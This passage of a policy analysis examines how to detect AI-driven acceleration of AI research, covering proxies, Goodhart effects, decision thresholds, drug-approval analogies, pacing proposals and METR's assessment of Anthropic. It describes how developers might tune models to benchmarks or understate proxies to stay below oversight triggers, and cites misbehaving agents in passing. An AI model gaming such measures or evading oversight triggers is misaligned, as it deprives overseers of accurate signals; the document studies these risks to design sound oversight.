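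The change from work that people direct to work that AI leads has no single date. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August implies that the two already coexist. So it would make more sense to classify pieces of work than models. A laboratory could keep separate records for each kind of work and test the proxy on both.

Within either kind of work, the laboratory can check each new release against the line fitted to earlier experiments. In the eight invented experiments used earlier to illustrate the surrogate threshold effect, an eightfold rise in code predicted a pace 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast. If the next staged release raised code eightfold and left the pace unchanged, the laboratory should stop relying on the line, unless the new experiment was so small that its own error could explain the difference. Detecting a gradual drift would take several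 releases, because one release can reveal only a large break.

### A proxy that becomes a target

A proxy can also mislead when people deliberately try to change it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An order to raise a number is a separate treatment from access to AI, and it can affect the proxy and the outcome differently. Experiments that varied only access to AI have not tested the effects of such an order.

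The company that He and colleagues studied gave such an order in June 2025, when its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In the last month, active developers each opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

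AI use probably explains much of the rise, but it's unclear how much. He et al. measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change in their colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026. But nobody randomised who used AI. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

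They also checked whether developers had reached the target without doing more work.

| Possible trick | What He and colleagues found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to the order and not to AI | Output rose only about 10% after the order itself, and most of the gain came as developers used AI more | Some developers may have begun chasing the target when they began using AI |
| Splitting work into smaller pieces | The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines | AI may write longer code for the same job |
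| Doing easy chores | New features rose 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests | The sorting relies on titles, which AI often writes, and some fixes may repair new AI code |
| Working longer | Active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, at most a fifth of the gain | Hours do not show what the work was worth |

The median pull request became 1.74 times as large, but the ten developers in Kwa's comparison wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI. The check on size is therefore weaker than it looks, because longer code for the same tasks could explain all of the growth.

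The study's evidence makes deliberate gaming of the count unlikely, but it does not show that the company got twice as much value. He and colleagues state that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this check would miss slower damage. Counting releases or users would measure value better, and in Demirer and colleagues' data those rose far less than coding activity did.

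Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed, which nobody had set as a target, fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review took over much of the work, but the count of merged pull requests did not reflect this change. A laboratory that sets a target for one measure should therefore track others that its staff have no reason to improve.

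Developers compete on benchmark scores, so they have a similar incentive to tune their models to benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warned that fixed metrics encourage developers to game them. Training data may also contain test questions. Both problems apply equally to the benchmarks behind a capability index.

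Tuning models to public tests makes progress appear to speed up or slow down only when the effort spent on tuning changes. Suppose the real abilities of a laboratory's models improve by 8 index points a year. If tuning adds 2 points every year, the index rises by 10 points a year and shows no acceleration. If the laboratory then tunes harder and gains 6 points a year from it, the index rises by 14, which looks like a 40% faster pace. If it later stops tuning, the yearly rise falls to 8, which looks like a slowdown. An outside evaluator could detect this by keeping some tests private and comparing models' gains on them with their gains on the public ones.

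### Reasons to keep a number low

A company has the opposite incentive, to prefer a low reading, when crossing a trigger would require it to publish reports, fund security projects or delay a model. There seems to be no documented case of an AI laboratory holding a number down for this purpose, so the concern rests on incentives.

A laboratory could understate a proxy without falsifying anything. It might leave automatically generated files out of its code count, credit a project to the person who supervised it rather than the model that led it, or survey staff before they have learned to use a new model. Each choice is defensible, but several together could keep the laboratory below a trigger for months. The simplest check is to fix the definitions in advance and publish any later change alongside figures under the old definition.

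A laboratory can also avoid finding out that its proxy is bad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* describes this problem in medicine, where a manufacturer whose drug won approval on an unvalidated surrogate may have little incentive to run a study that could discredit the surrogate. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency's statistical reviewers had found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' clinical results. Hsiao and colleagues note that the drug later proved to have no effect on patient outcomes, and its maker withdrew it. Similarly, if an AI company's preferred proxy keeps it below a trigger, the company has little reason to pay for an experiment that might show the proxy misses real accelerations. The Federation of American Scientists proposes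 that public agencies run or fund such studies for drugs, and the same argument applies to AI proxies.

Companies also have a commercial reason to report large gains, because investors like to hear that AI is making engineers far more productive. Anthropic, for example, included its 45-fold rise in code in a securities filing. A company that reports a large gain to investors and a small one in its risk report has to explain the difference, so outsiders should compare the two.

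### Using several proxies in different hands

A common reply to these worries is that a laboratory doesn't have to rely on one number. Someone who wanted to hide an acceleration would have to lower code counts, survey answers, AI's share of research and benchmark scores at the same time. Low benchmark scores would also reduce sales. Some proxies, such as Epoch AI's ECI, are outside the company's control.

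Outsiders can compute other proxies without asking the company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures how often people review code changes in the public AI repositories of 224 organisations. The rate stayed at about 80% for changes with no trace of AI and was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with such traces, although that gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Among the most automated contributors, which the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These rates are useful evidence on whether people are still checking the work, but traces of AI are easy to remove, and a laboratory's most important code is private.

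Using several proxies protects against distortion only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three proxies misses 30% of real accelerations. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same acceleration 2.7% of the time. If a common cause makes all three miss in 10% of cases, and they otherwise miss independently, this rises to 11%. Code counts, staff surveys and AI's share of research have a common cause of failure, since one company defines and reports all three. Time horizons and the ECI share another, because both rely largely on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

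Merging the proxies into one published index could make distortion easier, because staff who know the weights can work out which component takes the least effort to move. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) presents a method designed to predict long-term effects, not to resist manipulation. Reporting each proxy separately makes it easier to notice when one departs from the rest.

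The measures that outsiders control mostly cover released models and public code, so they would miss a speed-up that came from an unreleased model. To detect such a speed-up, an outside evaluator needs access to internal records, as METR had at Anthropic in October 2026, and some influence over which records it sees.

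## Setting the trigger when the evidence is incomplete

Even an evaluator with good access to a laboratory's records needs time. Lorica reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, reviewing performance data, computing power, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. This produced one estimate of one company's pace, and validating a proxy requires many such estimates. Bone density took 12 years to qualify, and the Institute for Progress expects that a new biomarker without trial data could take decades.

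A laboratory needs two years to collect eight pairs of effects. If AI doubled the pace of progress at the start of that period, the laboratory would have made four years of progress at the old rate before it could judge its proxy. It therefore has to set a trigger before it knows how good the proxy is.

### How sure a company has to be

Suppose a proxy has risen, and the company puts the probability that AI has really doubled the pace at p. If it takes a precaution and the pace has not doubled, it wastes C_false. If it does nothing and the pace has doubled, it loses C_miss, which is the harm the precaution would have prevented, minus what the precaution would have cost. So

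expected cost of acting wrongly = (1 − p) × C_false

expected cost of waiting wrongly = p × C_miss

Acting is the better choice when the second is larger than the first, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a real acceleration is five times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability that the acceleration is real exceeds 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. By the same formula, someone who insists on 95% certainty is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss.

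To apply the rule, a company has to turn a proxy reading into a probability. Say a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that its pace has doubled. Its code count would jump in 80% of real doublings, but also in 30% of periods without one. If the count jumps, Bayes' rule gives

p = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%

If the count stays flat, p falls to about 3%. The costs in the table are invented, in arbitrary units.

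| Precaution | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above | If the count jumps (23%) | If it stays flat (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log all internal use of AI agents | 1 | 99 | 1% | Act | Act |
| Bring in outside assessors | 10 | 50 | 17% | Act | Wait |
| Halt capability training | 400 | 600 | 40% | Wait | Wait |

More than three quarters of this proxy's alarms are false, but an alarm still justifies bringing in assessors. It falls far short of justifying a halt, and logging is worth doing whatever the count is, so the proxy changes only one of the three decisions. In general, a proxy is useful only for precautions whose thresholds lie between the two probabilities it can produce, here 3% and 23%. This proxy is therefore of no use to a company whose only planned response is a halt.

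Under the rule, a company also does not have to wait for the rule-in level, at which it can be nearly certain of a doubling. For the eight invented experiments, that level was a 380-fold rise in code. If we read the same prediction limits as probabilities, the chance of a doubling passes 17% at about a 22-fold rise.

### Who sets the costs

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm, and people disagree about that ratio by orders of magnitude. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" beside those of under-regulating it. If a miss is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. A forum writer, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that a pause would probably cause an AI winter because AI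 investment depends on momentum. The post also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the threshold is 67%.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a halt is reversible. Grace thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to go a very long time without restarting it. If so, a false alarm would delay the benefits by some months, whereas if wolajacy is right, we could lose nearly all of them. The argument matters much less for logging or outside assessment, which nobody expects to end the investment boom.

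Slowing down on a false alarm could also harm the United States strategically. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the country looks able to tolerate a slowdown because its real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a research lead of a few months. If so, a false alarm would do less harm, though the argument is weaker if export controls fail or if China pools its chips and American companies can't.

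A company that sets the ratio for itself will tend to set the threshold too high. Suppose a halt causes a loss of 10 units to the company and none to anyone else, while a miss causes a loss of 10 to the company and 90 to everyone else. The company's own threshold is 10/(10 + 10), or 50%, but it should be 10/(10 + 100), or about 9%, when everyone's losses are counted. Liability for harm would move some of the outside loss back onto the company, but a company can't pay for damage larger than everything it owns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that new AI laws should leave existing liability intact, but doubts that liability would be enough on its own.

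Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, his company was winning the race. A limit on everyone may well hurt the leader less than it hurts a company trying to catch up. That is a reason for someone else to choose the numbers, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Whoever chooses the weights given to a false alarm and a missed doubling should publish them before the proxy moves. Irving (2026) observes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence, and a 23% chance of a doubling is very ambiguous. A company that first discusses the weights after an alarm can easily find a ratio that lets it carry on.

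### How long detection takes

The risk of waiting for better evidence depends on how quickly that evidence arrives. The best score on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, had been rising by about 14 points a year, or 1.17 a month. This example assumes that individual frontier models scatter around that trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the pace doubles, scores rise above the old trend by another 1.17 points each month, so a typical new model is two standard deviations, or 6 points, above it after 6/1.17 ≈ 5.1 months. By then, the laboratory has made as much progress as it would have made in about ten months at the old rate.

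For other cases, let r be the old monthly rise, σ the scatter, k the number of standard deviations required, and m the multiple by which the pace has risen:

months until detection = kσ / (r(m − 1))

old-rate progress by then = m × kσ / (r(m − 1))

A fivefold acceleration is detected after 1.3 months, but by then the laboratory has made as much progress as it would have made in 6.4 months at the old rate. The second figure never falls below kσ/r, which is 5.1 months here, however large the acceleration factor m gets. A 50% acceleration takes 10.3 months to detect, and by then the laboratory has made more than 15 months' worth of old-rate progress.

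Lowering k speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. The last column below assumes six frontier models a year and no change in the pace.

| Required distance above the old trend | Months to detect a doubling | Old-rate progress by then | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 2.6 | 5.1 months | 65% |
| 2 standard deviations | 5.1 | 10.3 months | 13% |
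| 3 standard deviations | 7.7 | 15.4 months | 0.8% |

These delays are optimistic because they mark when a typical model crosses the line, and half of all models score lower than that. A new model has a 90% chance of scoring two standard deviations above the trend only after 8.4 months. The index also lags behind the research, because a better training method doesn't raise any score until somebody has trained a model with it. If a company commissions an 11-week assessment only after the index alarm at 5.1 months, it gets the result after nearly eight months. By then, AI has made as much progress as used to take 15 months. Anthropic has admitted that it recognised acceleration late.

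### Using early and late proxies together

Code counts and the share of research led by AI are available weekly, but they are poor evidence that research is speeding up. An index is better evidence but arrives months later. A staged trigger uses both, tying less demanding precautions to the early proxies and more demanding ones to the index.

Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example doubles its pace and its code count jumps immediately. The jump raises p from 10% to 23%. After 2.6 months, half of new models would score at least one standard deviation above the old trend, compared with 16% without a doubling. A model that does so multiplies the odds of a doubling by 0.50/0.16, or about 3.2. After 5.1 months, half would score at least two standard deviations above the old trend, compared with 2.3% without a doubling, so a model that does so multiplies the odds by about 22.

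| Months since the doubling | New evidence | Probability of a doubling | Precautions above their threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Code count jumps | 23% | Logging, outside assessors |
| 2.6 | A model scores one standard deviation above trend | 48% | The same, plus a halt |
| 5.1 | Another scores two standard deviations above | 95% | The same |

With these costs, the halt becomes worthwhile at a probability of 48%, two and a half months before the evidence would meet the usual statistical standard. A laboratory that had started with the index alone would have had no assessors on site when the first high score arrived. The multiplication assumes that the errors are independent. If the laboratory had just trained its models much harder on programming, that training could raise both the code count and the index, and the true probabilities would be lower.

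Two early proxies together can also form a separate stage. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that relies on AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-produced research. Either change alone might be harmless, but together they could be a serious concern. They also suggest confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals, which would let officials see early proxies that no company would publish.

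### Accelerated approval of drugs

Drug regulators have acted on unvalidated proxies for more than thirty years. In the 1980s Robert Temple of the FDA distinguished validated surrogates, which could support full approval, from surrogates "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, which could support provisional use. The Institute for Progress traces the FDA's accelerated approval pathway to this distinction. The agency created the pathway in 1992, at the height of the HIV/AIDS epidemic.

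The pathway is for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening conditions. The law requires that a drug's effect on the surrogate be reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, taking into account how severe, rare or common the condition is and whether patients have other treatments. It doesn't specify a probability, but it follows the same logic as the decision rule. When a disease is deadly and nothing else works, waiting does more harm, so weaker evidence is enough.

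In return, the manufacturer has to run a further trial after approval to confirm the benefit. If the trial fails to confirm it, the FDA may withdraw the approval. For example, the FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because the drug delayed tumour growth, then withdrew that approval when later trials found no effect on survival.

Often, though, confirmation comes late or never. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2016 against the advice of its own scientific staff, because a small trial had found a slight rise in a muscle protein. It later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and no completed study had confirmed a benefit for any of them when the Federation wrote. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory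 trials, and 35 of these had at least one trial past its planned completion date. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 cancer approvals for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for 20 of them, yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and it must set conditions for the trial, such as a target completion date. Manufacturers have to report progress every 180 days, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. These reforms address the main weakness of the old rules, which let a manufacturer keep selling its drug for as long as the trial dragged on.

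It can also help to have a second body judge the proxy. After the FDA approved aducanumab, an amyloid drug, three of the agency's advisers resigned. Medicare decided that if a drug in this class had been approved on a surrogate, it would cover the drug only for patients in randomised trials. Medicare did not have to accept the FDA's view of the proxy, and it had its own money at stake, since the list price was $56,000 a year per patient.

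### A provisional trigger

An AI company or a government could copy the arrangement as follows.

| Part | Accelerated approval | Provisional trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit | Probability of a doubling above a published threshold |
| Immediate effect | Patients can get the drug | Cheap precautions begin |
| Confirmation | A trial with a target date | A study of the laboratory's pace, with a date and method fixed in advance |
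| Judge | The FDA | A named outside body |
| If the study finds nothing | FDA may withdraw approval | Precautions end, but only if the study rules out a doubling |
| If the study is late | Drug usually stays on sale | Precautions stay in force |

The last row reverses the incentive that has troubled medicine. A manufacturer earns money while its trial is late, whereas a laboratory under precautions is burdened by every week of delay, so it has reason to hand over its records promptly. It also has reason to want a verdict of "no acceleration", so somebody else must judge the result, and an inconclusive study should not end the precautions.

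A company should not retire a proxy after only a few false alarms. With the weak code count, 77% of alarms are false even when everything works as intended, so three false alarms in a row would happen 46% of the time. A company that dropped the proxy after three would often be discarding a useful one. Ten in a row would be a better reason to drop it, since that would happen only about 7% of the time. The opposite mistake is to keep a bad proxy out of habit. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the FDA review its list of surrogates every year and gain explicit power to remove those without good evidence. An AI proxy could have an expiry date, after which the company must justify it again.

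A provisional trigger also needs someone to handle exceptions. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how to do this for a rule that requires testing new models before internal use. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor, which starts the testing period. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a higher body then confirms or revokes the decision. A provisional trigger could use the same early release and review, so that a company facing a cyberattack could use its best model without cancelling the rule.

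The analogy with drugs is imperfect because nobody can randomise whole laboratories, so the confirmatory study will provide weaker evidence than a drug trial. Also, a drug manufacturer applies for approval and supplies the data, whereas a laboratory does not want to cross a trigger and may not look for evidence that it has.

Safeguards can also hide the acceleration they respond to. If a trigger leads a company to restrict its strongest model and the company's research then returns to its normal pace, a later study will find no acceleration, and a correct alarm will look false. The study would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without the restrictions. Logging and outside assessment avoid this problem because they barely slow research, which is another reason to put them in the first stage.

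The most serious difference is that a missed acceleration can't be undone. When the FDA withdraws a drug, future patients stop taking it, but a laboratory can't erase its knowledge of the training methods its models discovered or recall a stolen model. After a false alarm, the company can usually lift the precaution and lose only time. The harm from a missed acceleration grows the longer it goes undetected, so a threshold that was right for the first month will be too high by the sixth.

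### Proposals for outside assessment and waiting periods

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, on the model of the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law for frontier companies with five elements:

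- A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Embedded evaluators at every frontier company.
- A waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model may help to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
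- Capability thresholds that block models whose safety and security have not kept up.

Amodei still opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The waiting period doesn't depend on measuring acceleration. A new model triggers it regardless of the pace of progress, so a company avoids most of the detection delay. It still requires a proxy for "significantly" more capable, and a developer could try to avoid triggering it by making many small improvements. annawang's version guards against this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements add up.

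Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will extend the delay if its safety and security work falls short. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and has paused general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers to catch misuse.

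Two attempts to model a wait suggest that its effect would be modest. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay to AI that fully automates AI research, and to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automated white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
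|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait, or 60 to 90 days for Lifland | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In Lifland's model, postponing pretraining by six weeks causes a delay of just two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a little too low. The agreement between the two attempts is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, and an earlier version of its forecasts badly underestimated how soon acceleration would arrive.

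Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, even if six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous point. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. The criticism is fair if the wait is meant as a brake, but a wait can also give time for an assessment. METR's 11 weeks would fit inside a 90-day wait, but not inside one of 60 or 14 days. A 14-day wait leaves time for little more than a check with prepared tests.

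Some critics would rather limit research directly than make it depend on an assessor's judgement. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to schemes that let a company proceed once auditors accept its argument that a model is safe. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a dangerous model, so the auditors' decisions would be unprincipled and open to favouritism and commercial pressure. They might also come too late. As a stopgap, Westover would bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or limit the computing power they use for that research.

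Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power and use at most 15% of it for capability research. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate such caps as about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap works immediately and a lag keeps working later.

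These limits have the advantage of needing no validated proxy for acceleration. But they apply whether or not research has sped up, so their supporters have in effect decided that p is already above the threshold for a burdensome measure. Westover says as much, citing recent security failures and misbehaving agents as sufficient evidence. Someone who puts a lower value on p, or expects more harm from a false alarm, will want the limits to apply only if research has sped up, and that again requires a validated proxy.

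*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching conditions gradually. A temporary pause would come first, followed by either minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, or a rule that only models at least nine months old can do AI research. A government would adjust the shares based on capability, measured with something like the ECI, including some private tests. The paper calls all of these "imperfect proxies" for risk. Its preferred final stage is a cap on risk itself, such as a chance of existential catastrophe below 1% a month, enforced by independent assessors. Risk would be the right quantity to limit, but assessors have even less evidence for checking estimates of it than for checking estimates of the pace of research.

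It is unclear whether any of this will become law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, count OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies urging strict limits. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reports that the presidential adviser David Sacks has asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission. The usual answer, given in the employees' statement, is that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure applies mainly to halts and long waits. It is a poor excuse for failing to log AI's work, let in assessors or publish a threshold, all of which a company can do this month without losing much ground to competitors.

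Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to pace AI soon and warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one by then. A provisional trigger can be ready sooner than a validated one, provided the study meant to confirm it has already begun.

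## Judging two laboratories' reports on their own pace

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own research, while Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. AI was writing most of the code at both companies. Neither company had a validated proxy, but the steps for validating one help separate what each company measured from what it inferred.

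### Anthropic's August report

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differ. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative.

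No known method could tell a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. But with a yes-or-no threshold, a company is tempted to report only whether its best estimate is above or below it, and "not yet" sounds like a firm negative. If Anthropic had published a probability that its pace had doubled, it might have been about one in three. If missing a doubling is five times as bad as a false alarm, any probability above 17% is enough to justify bringing in outside assessors. Anthropic did let assessors in that same month, but the public couldn't tell how close the estimate was to the threshold.

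METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. If they had, almost four months passed before the company announced this on 10 November. At 1.9 times the old pace, that is equivalent to more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

METR (2026) had already raised a related objection in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR wrote that the report's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could fully automate it.

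### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from its training runs, figures on training compute, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts of a future model's results. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so it relied on scores Anthropic had produced.

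The most useful records included the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. METR could use those dates to put a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. An outsider who watches only product launches can't do this, and may think the strongest model in use at a laboratory is a generation older than it is.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised this by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

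The only part of the evidence that outsiders can examine in any detail comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

| Estimate | Pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
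| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 |

### What the interval leaves out

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models or for assumptions about the test tasks' relative difficulty.

The second omission matters a great deal, because an index has to assume some spread of task difficulty to convert test results into ability. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, the index overstates the improvement of a new model that solves all of them, and recent progress looks too fast. When METR changed its assumption about the spread, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The data therefore give little reason to prefer 1.9 over other values in that range. METR's belief in a figure near 2 depends heavily on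 evidence that it could not publish.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case some of the later rise is an artefact and the lower figure is probably nearer the truth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case a scale that includes competitors' models would be a poor measure of Anthropic's. METR did not settle which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether the pace has nearly doubled or has risen by less than half.

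The unreleased models pushed the estimate in the other direction, from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card (the document of test results that comes with a model) to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to maintain. However, Anthropic also went through a slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later pace look more impressive.

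Even if we take the interval at face value, an estimate of 1.9 with those limits implies only about a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. Under the invented costs used earlier for provisional triggers, that is more than enough to justify logging and outside assessors, and right at the threshold for a halt.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A laboratory's models can improve faster because it trains them with more compute or finds better methods. METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That leaves better methods, which the company might have found sooner because of AI, because it had hired more people, or because it could run more experiments.

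METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause are redacted, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

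The staff reports of a roughly 12-fold uplift came from informal Slack polls in October, in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 12 would nearly triple Anthropic's total pace, which is well above METR's central estimate. Either the staff are overestimating again or new ideas have become harder to find, and the polls can't show which.

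The public evidence doesn't rule out either of two sceptical explanations. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR overlooked the chips researchers use for experiments, as opposed to those that train the final model. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for the tests. Using Greenblatt's exponents (0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute), Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

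An example shows how this works. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 2.5 and the company multiplies its research compute by 2.5 as well:

software progress = 2.5^0.55 × 2.5^0.45 = 2.5

As with the expanding laboratory, AI's share of the gain depends on how it is counted. AI without the extra chips would have made software progress 2.5^0.55, or about 1.66, times as fast. That is a gain of 0.66, or 44% of the total gain of 1.5. But the extra chips without AI would have made progress only 1.51 times as fast, so removing AI would reduce the gain by 0.99, or 66% of the total.

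There is some evidence that Anthropic has bought a lot more computing power. The company went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to short-term purchases of computing power. The spending total doesn't show how much was for experiments and how much for serving customers. Even if Tadepalli is right about research compute, AI may have been the reason for buying it. An assessor would have to decide whether to count that indirect effect as AI's.

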